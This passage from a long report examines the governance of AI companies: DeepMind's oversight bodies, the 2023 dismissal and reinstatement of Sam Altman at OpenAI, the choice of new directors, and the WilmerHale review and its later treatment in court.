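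Google said that the council could not work as intended in the current environment and that it would look for other ways to get outside opinions. It had wanted a range of views, which is reasonable for a company whose products reach people of every political persuasion. A council that its staff liked might have told it little about how everyone else saw AI. It was also reasonable for the petitioners to object that someone who opposed legal protections for a group should not advise on whether algorithms treat that group fairly.

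A start-up filling a tie-breaking board seat has two identifiable sides to satisfy, but Google did not. It chose all eight council members itself, and its staff, who had no formal say, had a veto in practice. An appointment that reassured conservatives in Washington could make the council unacceptable to Google's employees. Suleyman had also picked his reviewers alone, but without a comparable revolt. His panel had a narrower subject, and its members could claim expertise in it.

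The council would have been weak even if nobody had objected to its members. Eight part-time advisers meeting four times a year could not have followed many of Google's projects, and Google was free to ignore their advice.

The answers to the five questions differ widely among the three bodies:

| Question | DeepMind's ethics board | DeepMind Health reviewers | Google's 2019 council |
|---|---|---|---|
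| Who chose the members? | Undisclosed; one unnamed source put all three founders on it | Suleyman; under the 2018 terms, DeepMind had the final say | Google |
| Who could remove them? | Undisclosed | DeepMind could decline to renew them; the merger ended the panel | Google |
| What could they see? | DeepMind's plans, at one meeting at least | Almost everything in the health unit, but not Alphabet's plans | Nothing, as it closed before it met |
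| Who read their findings? | Nobody outside, as far as is known | The public | Nobody |
| What if the company ignored them? | A possible breach of contract, according to one unnamed source | Public criticism | Nothing |

### How DeepMind's oversight works now

Singh reports that when the talks ended in 2021, the plan was for an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives to review DeepMind's work. Executives may know the technology well and have the authority to stop a project, but they are not independent of the owner, and the founders had wanted independent oversight. By 2025 Google DeepMind also had two internal bodies led by company executives. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed projects, and the AGI Safety Council dealt with extreme risks.

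The British company still has its own board. DeepMind's directors report in *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, a statement for the 2024 financial year, that they acted in good faith to promote the company's long-term success and considered its stakeholders. Section 172 requires directors to pursue that success for the benefit of shareholders while having regard to employees, the community and others. Those other groups have no vote on who the directors are, as is also the case at an American public benefit corporation.

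Google took more direct control of DeepMind in August 2026. Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman, and Google did not appoint a successor. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and now reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, quotes three unnamed DeepMind engineers who saw this as a further loss of independence. A Google spokesperson disputed that, saying that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy and that Hassabis would concentrate on science and long-term strategy. There was also a commercial argument for the change, since DeepMind had repeatedly missed release dates for its main model. Research autonomy would let DeepMind choose what to study, but not refuse a customer or hold back a product.

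A dispute over military work tested that power. In 2018, after the Maven protests, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the promise from its published principles in February 2025. In April 2026 it signed a contract allowing the US Department of Defense to use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. OpenAI, Microsoft and others signed similar deals, so refusing could have cost Google business without keeping AI out of the Pentagon. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, resigned in June after months of internal lobbying that he said achieved nothing.

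Meanwhile, some of DeepMind's London staff had begun trying to form a union, which could bargain with Google without owning shares or holding board seats. Google declined to recognise it voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. By August the two sides already disagreed about which employees the union would represent, a person familiar with the talks told Nolan.

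## OpenAI in November 2023: choosing a board both sides would accept

OpenAI already had the kind of protection that DeepMind's founders wanted from Google, because no investor could vote out its board. On Friday 17 November 2023, four directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. By the following Tuesday, they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four had agreed to leave the board.

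Much of the evidence about the bargaining comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. A judge dismissed the suit in May 2026 after a jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The technology news site GeekWire notes that the exhibits are a partial record, selected to support Musk's case. They include many of Altman's messages to Microsoft but far less from the directors who dismissed him.

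### The old board and its complaint

The board had six members at the start of that week. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; the president, Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. The outsiders could not dismiss Altman if all three insiders opposed it, but Sutskever's vote gave them a majority.

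Sutskever had been gathering evidence for weeks. Farrow and Marantz (2026) report in *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* that he and like-minded colleagues compiled about seventy pages of staff messages and personnel documents. His memos accused Altman of misrepresenting facts to executives and directors and of deceiving them about safety procedures. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had supplied some of the material. Field reports in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* that all four directors signed the dismissal on 16 November and named Murati interim chief executive.

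The public learned almost none of this. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the directors' work, but it gave no examples. It also described most of the board as independent. Most of the four remaining directors were, but employees had held half the seats until that day.

The following year, Toner gave the example that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, Fortune (2024) reported. In court filings that GeekWire reviewed, Altman answered that ChatGPT was a "research preview" using existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. He acknowledged that he probably had not emailed the directors about the release itself.

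Emmett Shear, whom the directors brought in as a second interim chief executive, denied that they had acted over any specific disagreement on safety (Fortune, 2023), although many people assumed that the dispute was about safety. Toner also denied that they had wanted to slow OpenAI's work (Robison, 2023). A complaint about honesty suits an outside review better than a dispute about how fast to build AI, because reviewers can compare what a chief executive told the board with the company's records. But the directors did not share their evidence, so the staff and Microsoft could not check the accusation. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he never got a specific explanation, and he called the board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city".

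### What each side could threaten

The directors had the stronger legal position. They could stay as long as they liked and choose who filled the empty seats. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI's business and could veto changes to the company's structure, but it had no vote on the nonprofit's directors. The four directors had also removed Brockman from the board, which directors of an ordinary company could not have done. They presumably also held the powers of a nonprofit's members.

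But the directors could not make anyone keep working for them. Brockman quit within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research. Mollman (2023) reported that investors surprised by the dismissal raced to get Altman reinstated. By Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Nadella later confirmed Microsoft's estimate that hiring OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested shares.

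On Sunday the directors replaced Murati, who wanted to rehire Altman, with Shear. Nadella then announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and Brockman, and more than 750 OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to join them there. OpenAI had about 770 employees (Metz, 2023, *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO*), so nearly everyone had signed. Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. The three outside directors still had a three-to-one majority over him, so there was no deadlock for a court to break.

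The letter was a credible threat but weak evidence about whether Altman had misled the board. Most signers had never seen Sutskever's memos, which he had sent as disappearing messages. They may not have known about Murati's part either. Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her concerns had influenced the directors. Signing was also fairly safe because Microsoft had promised jobs, and staying at an OpenAI without Altman could cost employees money. The company had been arranging for them to sell some of their shares, and the sale would probably have fallen through if most of the staff left.

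Altman could go to Microsoft, but the company did not want to carry out its threat to hire him and his team. Nadella said in his deposition that hiring the team "was definitely not my preferred thing", though he thought it better than losing them to a competitor. A memo to Microsoft's board in January 2023 had projected a $92 billion return on its $13 billion investment, and GeekWire reports that Nadella confirmed the figures in court. A settlement would protect that investment without the extra $25 billion.

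Accounts differ on how much the threat worried the directors. Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and did not want his hand on artificial general intelligence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI brings back Sam Altman as CEO just days after his firing* (2023) cites an unnamed person familiar with the talks, who said the directors did not want the company to fail or its employees to defect. Murati was relaying an argument still in progress, and the unnamed person's account fits better with what the directors did two days later.

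If the directors had refused to settle, they would have kept their seats but lost most of the staff they were supposed to oversee. Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's existing technology, so the researchers could have continued much of their work at Microsoft, which had no duty to OpenAI's mission. A director who cared only about safety could therefore have had good reason to settle.

### Who wanted each term

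The talks began on Saturday. By Sunday D'Angelo was looking for a set of directors the rest of the board would accept, but Altman told Murati that he and Nadella had rejected the proposal. When she told him the directors stood by his dismissal, he asked why they had been saying all weekend that they wanted him back. He also offered to walk away if that would help. On Tuesday, Shear talked to the remaining directors, and the two sides reached an agreement in principle.

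| Term | Who wanted it | What the other side had wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Altman returns as chief executive | Altman, nearly all the staff, Microsoft and other investors | The directors had hired Shear to replace him |
| Altman and Brockman stay off the board | The old directors | Altman reportedly wanted a seat once the board grew |
| Sutskever, Toner and McCauley leave | Altman and the staff | The directors had resisted demands that they all resign |
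| D'Angelo stays | Probably the old directors, though it is unclear who first suggested it | Altman had demanded the resignation of everyone who voted to dismiss him |
| Bret Taylor and Larry Summers join | Altman put both names to Microsoft | The old directors wanted people who would stand up to Altman and Brockman |
| An outside review follows | The departing directors | Altman agreed to it |
| Microsoft gets a board observer | Microsoft | Microsoft reportedly wanted a full seat |

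The departing directors were partly defending an investigation already under way, which OpenAI had announced earlier in the week. Farrow and Marantz write that these directors would leave only if somebody investigated their allegations, including that Altman had set executives against one another and concealed financial interests. The directors also pressed for a new board that could oversee the inquiry independently. Altman agreed to an internal investigation of his conduct (Wodecki, 2023, *Sam Altman Returns as OpenAI CEO*).

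The formal terms were not bad for the old board, as Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* argued at the time. Altman and Brockman were off the board, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman was still on it, and the three-person board would appoint up to six more members. The value of these concessions depended heavily on Taylor and Summers, who held two of the three votes.

### The texts of 21 November

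On the Tuesday, Altman discussed possible directors in a text thread with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives, president and top lawyer Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott. The first public version of the thread left out the names of people who did not get a seat. A version that came out during Nadella's testimony in May 2026 restored many of those names, and GeekWire published the list.

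The initial plan was for five directors. Summers, a former US Treasury secretary and president of Harvard, was already on the list, and Altman said the other places were still open. Altman asked Nadella whether he would accept one candidate, and Nadella answered "No". Scott gave Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business, a "strong, strong no". He suggested Bing Gordon, a games executive and investor, but Nadella pointed out Gordon's connections to Amazon, where he had been a director for 14 years.

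Nadella testified that he objected to Greene and Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. Directors with such ties could pass OpenAI's secrets to a competitor, a risk DeepMind had learned about after sharing its plans with Musk and Hoffman. But Microsoft also sold AI products and competed with Google and Amazon, so excluding their allies protected its position as OpenAI's main partner as well as OpenAI's secrets. A director with experience in Google's cloud business might have been unusually good at judging whether OpenAI depended too much on Microsoft.

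The Microsoft executives suggested many board candidates of their own. Nadella proposed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the former head of the Gates Foundation, and Ursula Burns, the former head of Xerox. Smith suggested Anne Sweeney, a former Disney television executive who sat on Netflix's board, and Leslie Kilgore, Netflix's former marketing chief. Scott was enthusiastic about Belinda Johnson, formerly of Airbnb. He also listed Amy Rao, the co-chair of Human Rights Watch, and five people from business: Emilie Choi, Julia Hartz, Ciporra Herman, Maynard Webb and Jeff Weiner. He offered to leave Microsoft for six months and do the job himself, though he said he was not really serious.

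Most of these people had run companies or parts of them. Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of his suggestions had a background in safety. Nadella replied that he had not thought safety was the problem and that the board needed enough maturity to keep OpenAI from blowing up. That was a sensible way to choose new directors if the old board's main failure was clumsiness. But the old directors had complained that they could not rely on what the chief executive told them, and experience running a large company does not by itself make someone willing to challenge a chief executive.

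Altman eventually proposed to OpenAI's largest investor a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive. He added that "bret handles the investigation", which meant he was suggesting that Taylor supervise the investigation into Altman himself.

Smith had no recorded objection to Taylor, but he objected to Summers, whom he called smart "but so mercurial". He warned Altman, "Your future would be decided by Larry," and thought that too risky. Altman said he would accept Summers given their conversations and the state of the talks. He called the arrangement "bullshit", said he wanted to save the company, and asked whether the others could live with it. Nadella asked if he could call Summers that night.

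In court, Nadella said that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. He was legally right, since the three outside directors could have elected Greene or someone unknown to Microsoft. But in practice, Altman was asking Microsoft which names it would accept, and his power to refuse a deal came largely from Microsoft's offer to hire him and his staff. GeekWire calls this "something closer to a shadow veto". Microsoft did not get its way on everything, since Summers joined the board despite Smith's doubts. It is also unclear who first mentioned Greene. Microsoft's objection may have blocked a candidate the old directors wanted, or they may never have heard of the idea if it was Altman's.

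### Acceptable to whom?

Taylor and Summers were mutually acceptable in the sense that both sides agreed to them. The old directors controlled the vacant seats, and Altman would not return without a board he could accept. Although Altman had lost his job and his board seat and, like a dismissed founder under the model venture contract, had no formal say, he was proposing every member of the new board.

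Taylor had helped create Google Maps, served as chief technology officer of Facebook and run Salesforce jointly with its founder. He had also chaired Twitter's board in 2022, when Musk tried to back out of buying the company. Twitter sued, and Musk returned to his original offer (Fortune, 2025). Taylor could evidently stand up to a powerful man who was working against his company, but that is different from investigating a chief executive whom the staff and the largest investor want to keep.

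OpenAI had considered Taylor for a board seat before the crisis, and McCauley later testified that his deference to Altman had concerned her then. Her concern does not prove that he was biased, and she was herself a party to the dispute. But given that concern, her acceptance of him in November is weak evidence that she thought he would be an independent overseer. She may have accepted him only because she thought the alternatives were worse.

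Farrow and Marantz write that Altman had close conversations with both new directors, Taylor and Summers, before their selection. Altman publicly thanked them when he returned. In a message to staff on 29 November, he said that Taylor, Summers, the former congressman Will Hurd and Brian Chesky had "put their lives on hold" to support the mission. Chesky, a co-founder of Airbnb, had been advising Altman on his campaign to return. Altman also thanked McCauley, Toner and D'Angelo. It was not wrong for Taylor and Summers to help end the crisis, but they had helped to bring about Altman's return before they oversaw an inquiry that might have called it into question.

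Of the three directors, D'Angelo had voted to dismiss Altman, and Taylor was Altman's choice to handle the investigation. If they disagreed about Altman, Summers would decide, which is what Smith had warned about. Summers was therefore the closest thing the new board had to a tie-breaking director, and in Broughman's model an unpredictable tie-breaker can hurt both sides. Smith's complaint that Summers was mercurial is also some evidence that Altman did not have a safe majority, because if Altman had simply wanted to pack the board, he would probably have found someone his allies trusted more.

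Neither the staff, who had demanded Altman's return, nor the public, whom the nonprofit existed to benefit, had a vote on the new directors. The old directors represented the nonprofit's mission in the negotiations, and they had a few days left before most of the workforce might leave.

The best argument for the deal is that it kept OpenAI's researchers under a nonprofit board when they would otherwise probably have gone to Microsoft. Altman told staff that OpenAI had not lost a single employee or customer. Shear, whom the old directors had chosen, said the outcome had done the most for safety while treating everyone fairly. Meyer (2023), in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, thought Microsoft had done well because it gained influence without a takeover that might have attracted antitrust regulators. He expected OpenAI to move further from its roots in safety as a result.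 Even if the deal suited Microsoft, it could still be better for OpenAI's mission than a collapse.

This argument explains why the directors had to settle, and perhaps why they had to take Altman back, but not why the same two people should have both joined the board and supervised the review. A director who reassured Altman, Microsoft and the staff could help hold the company together, but the review needed a supervisor whom Altman had not proposed. The departing directors could have chosen a retired judge, for example, and the new board could have agreed not to replace that person. Altman might have refused, but no such proposal appears in the published messages. Instead, Altman, who had the most at stake, had a large part in choosing the supervisors, contrary to the usual guidance on special committees.

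The final arrangement differed slightly from Altman's text. He told staff that all three directors would oversee the review, but by 8 December a committee of Taylor and Summers had taken it on and hired the law firm WilmerHale. Leaving out D'Angelo meant that nobody who had voted for the dismissal would supervise the inquiry into it, consistent with the usual advice that directors should not review decisions they took part in.

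### The three directors since then

Taylor also ran Sierra, an AI start-up. Robison (2024) reported that he promised in February 2024 to withdraw from OpenAI decisions wherever the two companies' interests might overlap. This promise would deal with a conflict over a particular contract or product, but it would be harder to apply to broad questions that could affect almost any AI company, such as how quickly OpenAI should release its models.

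The board added several members in March 2024, including Desmond-Hellmann. Nadella had suggested her in the text thread, but as a former head of the Gates Foundation she was a natural candidate for the board of a large nonprofit, and the board may well have found her without his help. Altman also rejoined the board in 2024, so the old directors kept him off it only briefly.

Summers resigned in November 2025, after the release of his correspondence with the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. His departure removed the director whose vote Smith had thought hardest to predict, though it was unrelated to the dispute over Altman. Taylor and D'Angelo were still on the board in May 2026, when it had eight members including Altman. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* reports that seven of the eight also sat on the board of the for-profit company.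 The exception was Zico Kolter, who chaired the safety committee.

In July 2026, OpenAI added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) saw this as preparation for selling shares to the public. Taylor chaired both boards then and still did in September, when the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join the nonprofit's board. Christiano had led OpenAI's AI alignment research from 2017 to 2021, and he had the kind of safety background that the people Nadella suggested in 2023 had lacked. Altman had been a director again since 2024 and could vote on these appointments.

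## The WilmerHale review of Altman's dismissal

The departing directors gave up their seats partly in return for an investigation of Altman. In a short summary published in March 2024, OpenAI explained why the old board had dismissed him but said almost nothing about whether he had misled anyone. As a result, both sides have cited the review in their favor ever since.

### The mandate and the work

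On 8 December 2023, the special committee of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale. The two directors had interviewed "several leading law firms", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023). They chose the partners Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin to lead the work. Taylor promised "an effective and timely review" of the events behind the dismissal.

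Sahni was a former federal prosecutor who was about to become the firm's managing partner. OpenAI announced the hiring three days after a congressional hearing on antisemitism at which two university presidents coached by WilmerHale caused an outcry with their narrow, legalistic answers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023) quotes a law professor, James Park, who expected the review to help the new board make credible decisions. Simon Gaugush, another former prosecutor, said it "feels more like a showpiece" to restore the confidence of investors and staff. Both may have been right, since a board can want an investigation to be thorough and also to reassure people.

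WilmerHale (2016), in its guide to internal investigations, advises the committee and its lawyers to settle the scope early, including the issues and period they will examine. OpenAI has not published the documents that set the scope of this review, but described it as a review of "the events concerning" the removal of Altman and Brockman from the board and Altman's dismissal as chief executive. Lawyers with that assignment could reasonably stop once they had explained what happened in November. An assignment to find out whether Altman habitually misled people would have required them to examine each claim about his conduct.

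OpenAI also wrote that the firm examined management and governance issues that people had raised with the old board, and others that the lawyers identified. So the review apparently covered more than the week of Altman's dismissal, though OpenAI didn't list the issues.

WilmerHale read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews with former directors, their advisers, executives and other witnesses. It briefed the committee several times and finished in three months. The review seems to have been a serious effort, and the former directors cooperated although the firm could not have compelled them to.

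Current employees had more to worry about, because Altman was running the company throughout the review. OpenAI wrote that "many" of them cooperated but did not say whether others declined. *An OA update*, an online post from shortly before the review ended, repeated a claim that the investigators were not offering confidentiality. The claim is hearsay, though not offering confidentiality would be normal practice.

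That practice can deprive investigators of evidence. When Stanford University commissioned an outside review of research by its president, Marc Tessier-Lavigne, some sources refused to take part because the investigators would not guarantee their anonymity, according to The Stanford Daily's *Sources refused to participate in Stanford investigation of president*. Seven people who did give interviews felt that the investigators had acted in good faith, but Elisabeth Bik, who had first spotted a number of the problems in Tessier-Lavigne's papers, thought that they might have heard only one side.

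### What WilmerHale found

OpenAI's announcement runs to about 800 words, of which only about 200 set out the findings:

- A breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to the events of 17 November.
- The old board's public statement that day accurately described its decision and its reasons.
- The directors believed that dismissing Altman would ease internal management problems, and they did not expect to destabilize the company.
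- Worries about product safety or security did not cause the decision. Nor did the speed of development, the company's finances, or anything OpenAI had told its investors, customers and partners.
- They acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to address their concerns.
- They acted within their broad discretion to dismiss Altman, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

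The published findings do not include a judgment that the dismissal was wrong. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, interpreted the last finding to mean that WilmerHale had absolved the directors for firing Altman but had also found that they should not have fired him.

Directors would breach their duties by keeping a chief executive whose conduct was serious enough, such as stealing from the company. They have wide discretion when the conduct is much less serious. They can dismiss a chief executive they no longer trust, and courts will normally defer to them, or they can keep that person. WilmerHale placed Altman's conduct within this discretion, so the old board was free to dismiss him and the new board to keep him.

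A lawful decision can also be badly carried out. If the old directors had heard Altman's side before dismissing him, they could have corrected any mistakes in their evidence and had a better explanation ready for Microsoft and the staff. They might answer that a full inquiry would have alerted him, and that he and his allies needed only a few days to reverse the decision once they knew of it. If they never made a full inquiry, the WilmerHale review was the first real chance to find out whether their accusations were true.

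### Were the accusations true?

OpenAI's summary does not resolve the accusations against Altman. One concerned GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article based on a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes a meeting in the winter of 2022 at which Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to the model. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one.

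The public cannot tell from WilmerHale's statement that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" whether the lawyers checked the records and confirmed Toner's account, found that she had misunderstood, or never looked into the matter. Even if they confirmed her account, they could have concluded that Altman misled the board, deliberately or through carelessness, but that this did not oblige the directors to dismiss him.

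The finding about the old board's public statement has the same limit. The directors had announced that Altman was not consistently candid with them. WilmerHale confirmed that this was their real reason for dismissing him, but that does not establish that they were right. A "breakdown in trust" could result from a dishonest chief executive, an overly suspicious board or both.

Taylor and Summers did not publish any finding that Altman was honest with the directors. If WilmerHale had reached that finding, they would have had good reason to publish it, because it would have helped the company and its chief executive. The omission is weak evidence against Altman, since the lawyers may have avoided ruling on individual accusations, or the committee may have wanted to spare the former directors further embarrassment.

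The finding on safety is the easiest to misread, because the directors' loss of trust in Altman could have included what he told them about safety procedures. The same article reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval, and that the directors did not hear of it from Altman. A director who learned of this might have stopped trusting Altman's reports about safety checks without having any view on whether GPT-4 was dangerous. WilmerHale could then correctly report that the dismissal arose from lost trust and not from concern about a product.

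Similarly, WilmerHale found that OpenAI's statements to investors were not the reason for the dismissal, but it did not publicly confirm that those statements were accurate. The distinction is easy to miss, and it mattered at the time because the US securities regulator was reportedly examining whether OpenAI had misled its investors.

OpenAI published no separate finding on Brockman's conduct either, although WilmerHale was also assigned to review his removal from the board. A judge later noted in a ruling that the old directors had reviewed a memo about him before they acted (MLex, 2025).

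Farrow and Marantz report that, in a tense call after the dismissal, the directors pressed Altman to acknowledge a pattern of deception. People on the call remembered him replying, "I can't change my personality." In an interview about the article, The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow said that Altman now attributes the problem to a wish to please people and avoid conflict. Altman acknowledges that this caused trouble, particularly earlier in his career, and says that he has at least partly moved past it. His acknowledgement makes it more likely that the directors were reacting to something real, but it does not settle whether he meant to deceive them.

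### What the board did the same day

OpenAI published the summary on 8 March 2024, along with the resulting decisions. Taylor and Summers recommended that the full board endorse the November agreement to rehire Altman and Brockman, and the board expressed full confidence in both men. Taylor said, "We have unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI."

The board then consisted of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, so the unanimous decision presumably included D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman. He knew the old board's evidence and is harder to regard as Altman's ally. But he was deciding whether to remove a chief executive whom nearly all the staff had just fought to keep. He could have believed every accusation and still thought that a second dismissal would destroy the company.

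Altman rejoined the board that day. OpenAI also announced three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann; Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. All three had served on the boards of large companies. Before joining Sony, Seligman was a litigator who advised President Bill Clinton.

But the new directors joined after their colleagues had already made the main decision, declaring their confidence in Altman. Any newcomer who wanted to see the evidence would have had to question a conclusion that the chair had just announced as unanimous, while serving on the same board as Altman.

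The board also adopted new governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, and set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors to report misconduct. It created several new committees, including one on OpenAI's mission and strategy.

OpenAI did not explain which problems had prompted these changes. The previous directors had been surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, and OpenAI ended that ownership within weeks of the review. The stronger conflict policy may have been a response to his ownership of the fund or simply a routine improvement. Later inquiries into Altman's other investments suggest that the policy did not end concerns about his conflicts of interest.

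The hotline could help an employee who would have been afraid to speak to WilmerHale. But Murati and Sutskever had already found a way to reach the board in 2023, and a hotline does not enable directors to act on complaints like theirs and keep their seats.

### The argument in The Economist

On 26 May 2024, Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that AI companies cannot reliably govern themselves because the pressure to make a profit is too strong, and that governments must regulate them. They stood by the dismissal, writing that senior leaders had privately shared grave concerns about Altman with the old board and that his behavior had undermined the directors' oversight of important decisions and internal safety procedures.

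They also criticized the handling of the review. They wrote that OpenAI had given few specifics to support its conclusion that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal, and that it had not released the investigation's report to employees, the press or the public. Nobody had written a report. The two were among the directors who had insisted on the investigation, but they apparently did not know this more than two months after it ended.

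Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine a few days later. They rejected the former directors' account and said the committee had carefully considered ample input from both women. In their view, the findings showed that no AI safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman. They added that in six months of almost daily contact with OpenAI, they had found him forthcoming on all relevant issues.

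The two pairs were partly arguing about different things, and their claims can both be true. Toner and McCauley complained that the board could not oversee the company, including its safety procedures, without reliable information from its chief executive. Taylor and Summers answered that safety concerns had not required his removal. Toner and McCauley could also accept that the law did not force them to dismiss Altman, since they needed only the right to do so.

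Taylor and Summers's good opinion of Altman deserves some weight because they had heard the evidence, had seen him at work for six months, and had their own reputations at stake. But the previous directors said they had learned of important matters late or by accident, and a director who is missing information may think the chief executive is perfectly forthcoming until that information turns up. Taylor and Summers were also defending their own work, while Toner and McCauley had an obvious interest in vindicating a decision that had led to the loss of their seats.

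The detailed findings could have helped readers choose between these accounts. Taylor and Summers cited the review as their authority but told outsiders nothing about it beyond what was in the summary.

### What Farrow and Marantz found

In April 2026, Farrow and Marantz reported in The New Yorker that WilmerHale had given its findings orally and produced no written report. Many current and former employees told the reporters they were shocked by how little OpenAI had disclosed. Farrow told The Verge that many of the legal experts he spoke to found the lack of a written report extraordinary.

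Some of the criticism concerned the review's scope. In *OpenAI #16*, a commentary on the article, the blogger thezvi describes an inquiry that concentrated on possible crimes, in search of a way to acquit Altman, and neglected his wider record. The blogger calls the investigation "mostly fake", which goes further than the public evidence supports, given the number of documents and interviews. A search limited to crimes is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that the lawyers examined management and governance issues.

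The two accounts may still be compatible. WilmerHale could have collected evidence on a wide range of conduct and then judged it against a narrow question, such as whether any of it legally required Altman's removal. A lawyer might answer that question with "did not mandate removal." The old directors had instead asked whether they could rely on what Altman told them. Only the engagement letter, the board's resolutions and the lawyers' notes could show which question guided the review.

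Altman told the reporters he believed that everyone who joined the board after his return had received the oral briefings on the findings. A person with direct knowledge of the matter called this "an absolute, outright lie". Farrow thinks the claim was untrue but allows that Altman may have been misinformed. Altman would not necessarily know, and ideally should not know, what the committee told other directors about an investigation into him.

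Some board members told Farrow and Marantz that continuing questions about the review's integrity could create what one called "a need for another investigation". Complaints from directors carry more weight than those from outsiders, because a director has a duty to oversee the chief executive and can normally expect to see the board's own records. In this case, a director who missed the briefings had no report to ask for and could get only another person's recollection.

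Since Summers left the board in November 2025, Taylor has been the only director publicly known to have heard WilmerHale's briefings. The nonprofit's other directors may have to rely on the memory of Taylor, who oversaw the review and has publicly defended it.

The secrecy also affected people who had taken Altman's side. Farrow said that several investors who fought for his return knew little about the accusations, and that some now think they should have been more concerned. The old directors share the blame, since they refused to explain themselves in November 2023. A fuller account the following March would have informed those investors while the new board was still deciding what to do.

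### The review in court

OpenAI's decision to keep the findings private limited how it could use them in Musk's lawsuit. Before the trial, Musk asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to keep evidence about the review from the jury. He argued that the evidence was hearsay and unfairly prejudicial, and that OpenAI had been selective in what it disclosed and what it withheld as privileged.

*Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) granted most of his request. OpenAI's witnesses could tell jurors that the company had consulted lawyers about the dismissal, but not that a prominent law firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied. The judge also saw no basis for admitting the press release about the results or the related resolutions. She reasoned that if OpenAI used the scope or nature of the investigation to strengthen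 its case, the court would need a "mini-trial" about the investigation.

She was applying the rules of evidence and did not find that WilmerHale had done poor work. But her concern also applies outside a courtroom, because people who hear that a respected firm investigated and found no need to remove Altman may give great weight to a finding they cannot test.

The same order allowed questions to Toner about her Economist article because she had written it herself. The jury could therefore hear Toner's side under oath, but OpenAI could not cite the independent review in response.

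The lawsuit also brought out evidence that the review had not made public. In July 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give Musk documents about the dismissal (Eslinger, 2025, *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit*). That October, Gonzalez Rogers upheld an order for Sutskever to hand over his memo about Brockman.

At the trial, former directors testified that they had removed Altman because of a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Their testimony supports WilmerHale's finding that their original statement gave their real reasons. Altman answered "I believe so" when Musk's lawyer opened his cross-examination by asking whether he was completely trustworthy.

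Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was a poor substitute for a review, because Musk ran a competitor and his lawyers picked the evidence that helped him. But they could question witnesses in public, and OpenAI's lawyers could challenge the answers. Without the suit, Sutskever's memos and the former directors' sworn accounts might never have become public.

### Published reports and the case for writing nothing down

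Farrow contrasts the OpenAI review with WilmerHale's earlier work on Enron, an energy trader, and WorldCom, a telephone company, both of which collapsed after accounting frauds. The firm, then under a different name, worked for special committees of the companies' boards, and both committees published reports of hundreds of pages.

Enron's committee resembled OpenAI's in that its chairman, the law school dean William Powers, joined the board after the scandal broke in order to lead the investigation. In the published report, his committee named executives, explained their transactions and criticized Enron's own directors. It also listed the limits of its work, including that it could not force outsiders to hand over documents, so readers could judge how far to trust its findings.

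| Review | Who oversaw or commissioned it | The situation at the time | What the public received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron, 2002 | A special committee of the board | The company was bankrupt and under federal investigation | A report of more than 200 pages |
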